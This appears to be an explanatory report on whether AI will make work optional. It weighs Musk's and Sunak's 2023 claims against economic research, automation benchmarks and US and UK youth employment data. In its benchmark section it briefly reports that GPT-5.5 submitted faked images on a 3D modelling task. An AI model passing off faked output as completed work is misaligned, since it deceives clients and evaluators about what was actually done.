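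The share over 40 years is much smaller. According to a summary of newer work by the same economists, published by MIT's Stone Center (2026), 18 per cent of American workers between 2011 and 2023 were in jobs introduced since 1970. The two estimates may not count new work in the same way, but Sunak's figure was probably at least three times too high.

Even the 60 per cent is approximate, because the census does not record how many people hold each detailed title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if half the titles in an occupation were new, half its workers held them. A new title also does not always mean a new activity. "Sommelier" entered the index in 2010, but restaurants had employed people to serve wine long before.

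Sunak's general point still holds after the correction. The MIT report found no rigorous evidence that automation had ever reduced total employment over a sustained period, but it warned that "no economic law dictates" that new work will make up for the old. Autor and colleagues found that new job titles appear where inventions make a worker's output better or more varied, as solar panels did for electricians. Inventions that replace workers' tasks created no new titles and reduced employment. These losses seem to have grown since 1980, while the gains from inventions that help workers have not.

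The bigger difficulty is that people got the new jobs because machines could not do them. Korinek and Suh use the example of prompt engineering, the job of writing instructions for AI models. This new job combines abilities that people already had, such as reading a text, judging it and deciding whether to try again. A machine with all of those abilities could do the job as soon as it existed. *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2026) attributes the higher pay in new work to scarce expertise, and expertise that anyone can copy onto another computer is not scarce. The past is therefore good evidence about the years when AI can do a lot but not everything, which is when Sunak's retraining would help, but it is very weak evidence about the point Musk was describing, when AI can do everything.

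New work could continue even after AI can do everything, if customers want a person to do it. Korinek and Suh call such work "nostalgic jobs" and give priests, judges and lawmakers as examples. In their model, enough of these jobs would keep wages growing even when machines could do everything. Some look less secure than others, since it will be hard to justify sending defendants to a human judge once an AI judge is clearly fairer. *On comparative advantage and AGI*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, adds entertainment, sport and companionship to the list, but points out that although people still keep horses for pleasure, they keep far fewer than before the car. Sport will not employ many people, because millions can watch the same few athletes. Care and companionship could employ many, if the people who want them can pay.

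### Who gets the income?

In Restrepo's economy, almost all the money goes to whoever owns the computing power. Everyone is rich if everyone owns a share, but if a few companies own it, everyone else has a small wage and whatever the owners or the government give them. Either outcome is possible when machines can do everything, so Musk needs a further argument to show that abundance would bring a high income for all.

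Musk's best argument is that ownership will matter less once most things cost almost nothing. A billionaire and a schoolchild already use much the same search engine. He made this case again at the White House in September 2026, saying that robots and superintelligence would give everyone in the world "better medical care than anyone here, including me", as Hilotin (2026) reported in Gulf News. If diagnosis, teaching and manufactured goods became as cheap as a web search, even a very small income would buy a great deal.

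A universal high income works for things machines can make more of. Fox Business' *Elon Musk backs ‘universal high income’ to combat AI job losses* (2026) quoted Pratyush Rai, who runs an AI company, as replying that if everyone gets a high income, "everyone's competing for the same houses, land, schools". Pressure on housing might ease if people no longer had to live near their work. But homes by the beach or in central London would still go to the highest bidder, and landlords could raise rents to take much of a payment that every tenant receives.

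Musk has also come to support sending people money. In 2018 he said a universal income would be necessary if AI took over most jobs, as McGlauflin and Abrams (2023) recalled in *Elon Musk says AI will remove need for jobs*. In April 2026 he posted that "checks issued by the Federal government" were the best way to deal with unemployment caused by AI. His universal high income then differed from a basic income mostly in size. In *What Elon Musk Gets Right and Wrong About Universal Basic Income*, Widerquist (2026) calls the new name "little more than a rebranding", since supporters of basic income, himself included, have argued for decades for the highest payment an economy can sustain.

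Musk says the cheques would not cause inflation because AI and robots will increase output faster than the government increases the money supply. The arithmetic is sound, since prices would fall by a quarter if output doubled while the money supply grew by half and people spent money at the same rate as before. In June he predicted that governments would be "desperately" fighting deflation. The Miami Herald's *Elon Musk has a radical fix for an AI-dominated economy* (2026) reported that most economists expect AI to slow price rises rather than reverse them, and found no dollar figure or funding plan in what Musk had written.

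Sanjeev Sanyal, a former adviser to India's finance ministry, replied that the policy would bankrupt any government that tried it. But he was rejecting Musk's premise, because he denied that AI would produce enough goods to prevent inflation. Widerquist's objection is better because he grants that AI may produce that abundance. He thinks it unwise to rely on output growing faster than the payments every year, and would tax the wealthy to limit their spending in years when it doesn't. He also thinks low pay and insecurity already justify a basic income, whether or not AI ever takes everyone's job.

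Taxing wages would raise little once wages are a tiny part of national income, so the money would have to come from capital. Knight (2026), in *Basic Income is proposed by several AI leaders*, collects several proposals. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, suggests taxes on the relevant companies or a higher capital gains tax. Sam Altman of OpenAI prefers public wealth funds that give citizens a stake in AI. Robert Reich, a former US labour secretary, describes a national fund that owns half of all AI shares and pays everyone a yearly dividend. A fund gives people something they own, whereas a later government can cut a payment. It is also easier to set up before the shares become enormously valuable. Reich asks where the political will for any of this would come from, which is harder to answer if workers can no longer apply pressure by striking.

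### Does work give life meaning?

Sunak worried that people would lose their drive and purpose even if they had an income without working, and research on unemployment gives him some support. *Marienthal* (Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel, 1933) studied an Austrian village after its textile factory closed. The villagers had far more time to read, yet they borrowed fewer library books, and many struggled to say how they had spent the day. They were also very poor, which could explain much of this. *Why Are the Unemployed So Unhappy?* (Winkelmann and Winkelmann, 1998) followed the same German men over several years and found that losing a job reduced their satisfaction with life by much more than the lost income could explain.

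But these people were out of work while most others had jobs, and the comparison may have been part of what hurt. *Changing Identity* (Hetschko, Knabe and Schöb, 2014) looked at Germans who went straight from long-term unemployment into retirement. They had no job before or after, so their daily lives hardly changed, but they became markedly more satisfied, probably because society expects people of working age, but not pensioners, to work. If nobody had to work, the shame of not working might disappear, which favours Musk's view.

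Musk was also right, in his comparison with sport, that an activity can be worth doing even when a machine does it better. This applies to amateur joggers as well as Olympic champions. But a job also lets people know that others rely on them, which jogging does not. Restrepo thinks people would lose this. "Today, if half of us stopped working, the economy would collapse," he writes, whereas after AGI "we would not be missed".

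Musk means that the economy would not need our work. Children would still need their parents, and friends would still need each other, and many people already find more purpose in those relationships than in their jobs. Sunak's concern is strongest for people who don't. The evidence from the German pensioners can't settle it, because most of them had worked for years and could feel they had done their share. People who grew up knowing that nobody would ever need their work would have no such past.

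## How have the predictions fared since 2023?

It is too early to say that Musk was wrong about jobs. He gave no date in 2023, and in late 2025 he said that work would become optional in 10 to 20 years. Sunak was talking about the nearer future, and by 2026 he was less sure of his answer.

### What the two men have said since

In May 2024 Musk told VivaTech, a technology conference in Paris, that "in a benign scenario probably none of us will have a job" (Fortune, 2024), but he again did not say when. *Elon Musk says AI will take all our jobs* (Kelly, 2024) quoted him as adding that people could still do a job that was "kinda like a hobby".

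Musk gave a timescale for work becoming optional on 19 November 2025, at an investment forum in Washington. "I don't know what long term is, maybe it's 10, 20 years," he said, and he compared working to growing vegetables you could buy in a shop (Fox Business, *Elon Musk predicts work will be 'optional' in coming decades*). Eleven days later he told a podcast that it would take less than 20 years and "maybe even as little as 10 or 15" (Coacci, 2025, *Forget the four-day workweek, Elon Musk predicts you won’t have to work*). The earliest of these dates is 2035, and the wording suggests a guess rather than a calculation.

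In 2026 Musk talked more about governments giving people money. He called for federal cheques in April, and in June he said governments would "issue money to people". In July he wrote again that work would be optional.

At the White House on 29 September, Musk promised better medical care for everyone, and a reporter called out, "Not if they haven't got a job." Musk replied, "Well, jobs are going to change. Jobs have always changed" (Stanciuc, 2026, *“AI, or SI, pardon me” will give you better healthcare*). He recalled the buildings full of people who once worked out bank interest by hand, and said nobody wants that work back.

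This is close to what Sunak told him in 2023, and it fits badly with Musk's own forecast. People who had calculated interest could move to other work because the new machines did only arithmetic, but an AI that can do everything would not be limited in that way. Hilotin took Musk to mean that demand for people could stay strong during the transition. If so, Musk's two statements are about different periods. Musk also repeated his forecast of a universal high income that day. He seems to have changed his emphasis for an audience worried about unemployment. He did not address the reporter's point, presumably that many Americans get their health insurance from an employer.

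Sunak's position has shifted further since 2023. At Stanford's Hoover Institution on 17 March 2026, he said that, on a conservative estimate, AI would have "twice the impact of the Industrial Revolution" in half the time. He still recommended retraining and pointed to the more flexible student funding he had introduced as prime minister, according to Stanford University's *What should governments do about AI and jobs?* (2026).

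In April Sunak told the BBC that graduates were right to worry about finding first jobs. Chief executives were telling him privately that "flat is the new up", meaning they expected to grow without hiring many more people. He said law, accountancy and the creative industries had become harder to enter. Islam's *AI is flattening the jobs market for young people, says Sunak* also quoted him as saying that AI's effect on employment "may be different to previous technology cycles". He wanted to abolish National Insurance, the British payroll tax, "over time" and tax company profits instead. An employer pays National Insurance on a new employee but not on a subscription to an AI model, so the tax encourages firms to choose the model.

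Sunak explained his doubts to Elliott (2026), in *Rishi Sunak On AI*. He said new jobs have always appeared eventually, but AI may destroy old ones first. It also affects many fields at once, whereas earlier technologies left people other kinds of work to go to. To illustrate the speed, he said electricity took about 70 years to reach 100 million users and ChatGPT took two months. That comparison is weak because households had to wait for cables before they could get electricity, while anyone with a phone could use ChatGPT for free. Employment depends on how fast companies reorganise their work, which takes much longer than gaining users. His point about breadth is better, but it weakens the case for his own policy of retraining, which helps less if AI is also spreading through the occupation a person retrains for.

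Sunak has therefore changed his mind about how far history can reassure people. He has not adopted Musk's view that jobs will become unnecessary, and he still wants AI to help people do their work. He also regretted not preparing the country while he was in office, saying "I wish I had done more on it." His evidence from chief executives is second-hand. He advises two companies that sell AI, though they would not obviously want a higher tax on profits.

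### How much work can AI do?

The most direct test of whether AI can do people's jobs is to give it paid work and ask whether the client would accept the result. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) did this with freelance projects in *Remote Labor Index*, a joint effort of the research non-profit Center for AI Safety and the training-data supplier Scale AI.

The index has 240 real projects from the freelancing site Upwork, in 23 fields including architecture, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours, and the mean was 28.9. An AI agent gets the client's brief and files, and human judges compare its work with the professional's. A project counts as automated if the judges think a reasonable client would accept the AI's work. These details come from *AI打工大排行* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet Xinzhiyuan.

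In October 2025 the best agent, Manus, succeeded on 2.5 per cent of the projects, or about six of them. By July 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 had reached 16.1 per cent. In November 2026 its successor, Fable 5.2, scored 41.3 per cent at high effort. Three other models listed in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* scored between 17.9 and 21.3 per cent.

Some of that gain came from the software around the models. In the July tests, a second agent acted as a demanding client, checking each file against the brief and sending bad work back. Fable 5 could also spend $150 on each project, while the other models could spend $50. The gain is still real, because employers can use the same methods, but the scores do not measure the models alone.

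The July tests also showed why human judges are necessary. Xinzhiyuan reported that AI judges overrated GPT-5.5 almost threefold. In one 3D modelling project, GPT-5.5 submitted faked images, which a judge could detect only by opening the 3D model and inspecting its geometry.

The index covers only work that a freelancer can do alone and deliver as files. Most jobs also involve colleagues, changing instructions and unwritten knowledge. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, tried to get closer to these conditions by testing models on its own staff's regular tasks, such as graphic design and planning research projects. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, earned 65 per cent of the marks on average. A month later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026)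 reported that none of six models, including those two, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. Partly correct work can still save time, but somebody has to find and fix the mistakes.

Automation of physical work is further behind. In November 2026 Google DeepMind announced that a humanoid robot running its models had picked and packed car parts on Mercedes-Benz production lines with 96 per cent success. This was a proof of concept for one kind of task, and a robot with that failure rate still needs a person nearby. General-purpose models are also learning to control robots. On RoboDojo, a simulated test, Anthropic reported a score of 64.9 per cent for Fable 5.2 and no more than 39.4 per cent for the three other models it listed.

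Ioana Marinescu, an economist at the University of Pennsylvania, agrees with Musk that work is heading towards full automation but doubts his dates. In a January 2026 Fortune article, she said that robots remain expensive and highly specialised, and that each further advance tends to be harder because engineers have already been improving machines for two centuries. Musk's humanoid robot, Optimus, has had repeated production delays.

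As of December 2026, AI cannot do everything, and Musk never said that it would by now. AI has improved at office work so quickly that his range of 10 to 20 years is hard to dismiss, at least for work done on a computer. There is much less evidence for that range in jobs like plumbing or nursing.

### Musk's figures on speed and open models

Musk also told Sunak that AI's capability was growing five- to tenfold a year. He did not say what measure he was using, and whether the claim has held up depends heavily on it.

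He may have meant the computing power used to train leading models, which Epoch AI estimated in 2024 was growing four- to fivefold a year. That is near his lower figure, but it measures what goes into a model rather than what the model can do. He may instead have meant price. The payments company Ramp found in April 2025 that businesses were paying $2.50 for a million tokens, the fragments of text that models process, down from $10 a year earlier. The price had fallen fourfold while the models improved.

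The best score on the Remote Labor Index rose more than sixteenfold in thirteen months, from 2.5 to 41.3 per cent, which would make Musk's prediction too cautious. But the share of projects that AI failed fell by less than half, from 97.5 to 58.7 per cent. The score also cannot rise fivefold again, because it cannot exceed 100 per cent. Musk was right that progress would be very fast, but his multiple has no meaning unless someone specifies what it measures.

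His estimate that open models were six to twelve months behind closed ones is easier to check, by counting the months until an open model matches the best closed model's score on a test. The gap varies between tests, and it will look too small if developers have trained an open model to do well on the test used. The best open models were still some months behind in late 2026, which is compatible with his estimate.

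### Jobs in the United States

The most detailed evidence about AI and jobs comes from the payroll company ADP. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) followed between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month, at firms that stayed in the data from January 2021 to June 2026. It sorted occupations into five groups by exposure, meaning how far language models could do or speed up their tasks.

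Among people aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups most exposed to AI fell by about 11 per cent between November 2022, when OpenAI released ChatGPT, and June 2026. In the other three groups it grew by about 10 per cent. Employment in the exposed groups was therefore 19 per cent lower than if it had grown at the same rate as in the others, compared with 15 per cent lower in July 2025. Older workers had no comparable gap.

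Young people lost jobs mostly because firms stopped hiring them, rather than because firms dismissed them. The losses were in occupations where people use AI to do tasks for them. Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured this use from records of requests to Claude. Where people mostly use AI to help with their own work, employment held steady or grew. So Sunak's 2023 description of AI as a co-pilot is accurate for some occupations and wrong for others. An earlier study that Brynjolfsson described at the Hoover Institution also supports Sunak. In that study, AI raised productivity at a large call centre by 14 per cent on average, and the newest and weakest staff gained most.

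It is much less certain that AI caused the gap. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared only the most and least exposed occupations, the difference for young workers was about 18 percentage points. It fell to 9 when they adjusted for how many people in each occupation had degrees. When they also adjusted for interest rates and remote work, it was 8 points, and the margin of error included zero. The adjustment for degrees is hard to interpret. It hides part of AI's effect if AI mainly replaces graduates, but without it, the estimate of AI's effect would include any cuts in graduate hiring that employers made for other reasons.

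There are other reasons for caution. The two kinds of occupation had already diverged during the pandemic, although the gap had closed by late 2022. ADP's clients are larger than the average firm, and the pattern is weaker in national surveys. In a summary of the update, *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues acknowledge that their estimates allowing for each firm's overall hiring, the headline result of the first version in 2025, now depend more on how they do the calculation. However, the gap kept widening long after interest rates peaked, and it remains when they exclude technology firms and computer occupations.

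The Yale Budget Lab, an economic policy research centre, reported in *Evaluating the Impact of AI on the Labor Market* (2025) that exposure to AI had no visible relation to employment or unemployment. Its researchers, working with the Brookings Institution, found that the share of Americans in highly exposed jobs had not shrunk and that no more of the unemployed came from such jobs than before, according to NewsNation's *Has the AI apocalypse arrived?* The mix of occupations was changing somewhat faster than in earlier periods, but the faster change had begun before AI spread. The lab's June 2026 update came to the same conclusion and compared the pace of change to that seen when computers and the internet arrived, according to Traders Union's *U.S. labor market sees limited AI job disruption, Yale analysis finds*.

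The two sets of results are compatible. Yale looked at the whole labour market. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the ADP sample, so even a large fall in their hiring barely changes the total. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found no widespread displacement either. Total employment in their sample rose by about 6 per cent, and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed occupations.

AI is also creating some work, as Sunak said it would. LinkedIn's chief economist, Karin Kimbrough, told the Hoover Institution that AI had led to about 1.3 million new job postings, though hiring of medical transcriptionists, legal assistants and copywriters had almost stopped.

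Even if AI caused the entire gap, that would show only that employers need fewer beginners in certain occupations, which is far from nobody needing any workers. But rising employment in 2026 is not evidence against Musk either, because in Korinek and Suh's model the harm to workers comes late.

### Young people's jobs in Britain

The British figures for entry-level jobs are worse, and AI accounts for less of the decline. Employers advertised 8,383 graduate vacancies in July 2026, according to *Graduate Job Vacancies Plunge to 8,383, Reaching a Ten-Year Low* (IBTimes UK, 2026). That was 45.6 per cent fewer than a year earlier and the fewest since the job site Adzuna began counting in 2016. Adzuna attributed the fall mainly to employers controlling costs.

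About a million people aged 16 to 24 were not in education, employment or training, a broader measure than youth unemployment because it includes people who are not looking for work. The government asked Alan Milburn, a former Labour health secretary, to find out why. His final report, *From a Welfare State to a Working State* (2026), which the Department for Work and Pensions published on 17 November, rejects the idea that young people are lazy: "What too many of them lack is not effort. It is opportunity." He proposes a ten-year programme to guarantee every young person the chance to "earn or learn". Elton (2026), in *Milburn Review*, described the report as a call for a "complete system reset".

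Hiring has become more expensive. The government raised employers' National Insurance contributions by £25 billion and raised the minimum wage. The British Retail Consortium, a trade body that lobbies against such costs, says the cost of employing an entry-level worker rose in April 2025 by 10 per cent for full-time staff and 13 per cent for part-time staff. In his interim report in May, Milburn accepted that these measures had added to costs. But he said the rise in youth inactivity "long precedes" them, according to City AM's *Milburn review*.

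Demand for workers is weak too. Mughal and Zafar (2026) note in *Britain cannot upskill its way out of the youth jobs crisis* that the country had 707,000 vacancies between May and July 2026, the lowest number in more than five years. They argue that better training cannot create jobs that employers are not offering, which is a problem for the policy Sunak has favoured since 2023. Of Milburn's million young people, 84 per cent want work, education or training, and 15 per cent already have a degree.

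Those figures limit how much AI can explain. Language models threaten graduate office work most, and about 85 per cent of this group are not graduates. Half of all young employees work in shops, hotels, restaurants, health and social care. Chatbots are not doing waiters' work, but vacancies in hospitality have fallen by around half in four years, according to Morning Advertiser's *Employment costs ‘must fall’ to unlock youth jobs, UKH warns* (2026).

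Janine Chamberlin, who runs LinkedIn in Britain, also blames the economy. She told Koopman (2026), in *'AI is not killing all these jobs'*, that hiring had not fallen most in the roles most exposed to AI. Hiring was down 24 per cent nationally from before the pandemic, and 32 per cent in London, which she attributed mainly to four hard years for the economy. LinkedIn belongs to Microsoft, which sells AI, so she has some interest in this conclusion. She also compared different roles, whereas the American gap appeared between younger and older people in the same roles. AI could therefore have reduced the hiring of beginners even if she is right about occupations as a whole.

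Higher costs and AI can also combine to reduce hiring. The Institute for the Future of Work, alongside a London taskforce on AI and jobs, has talked to employers in finance, law and the creative industries. The employers said that higher National Insurance was making them think twice about hiring beginners, and that AI offered "a tempting alternative". An employer who cites cost as the reason for cutting a graduate scheme may be able to cut it only because AI can now do part of the work. Surveys that ask for one main reason will miss this. Sunak's plan to abolish National Insurance would help in such cases, but it would do less for a restaurant short of customers.
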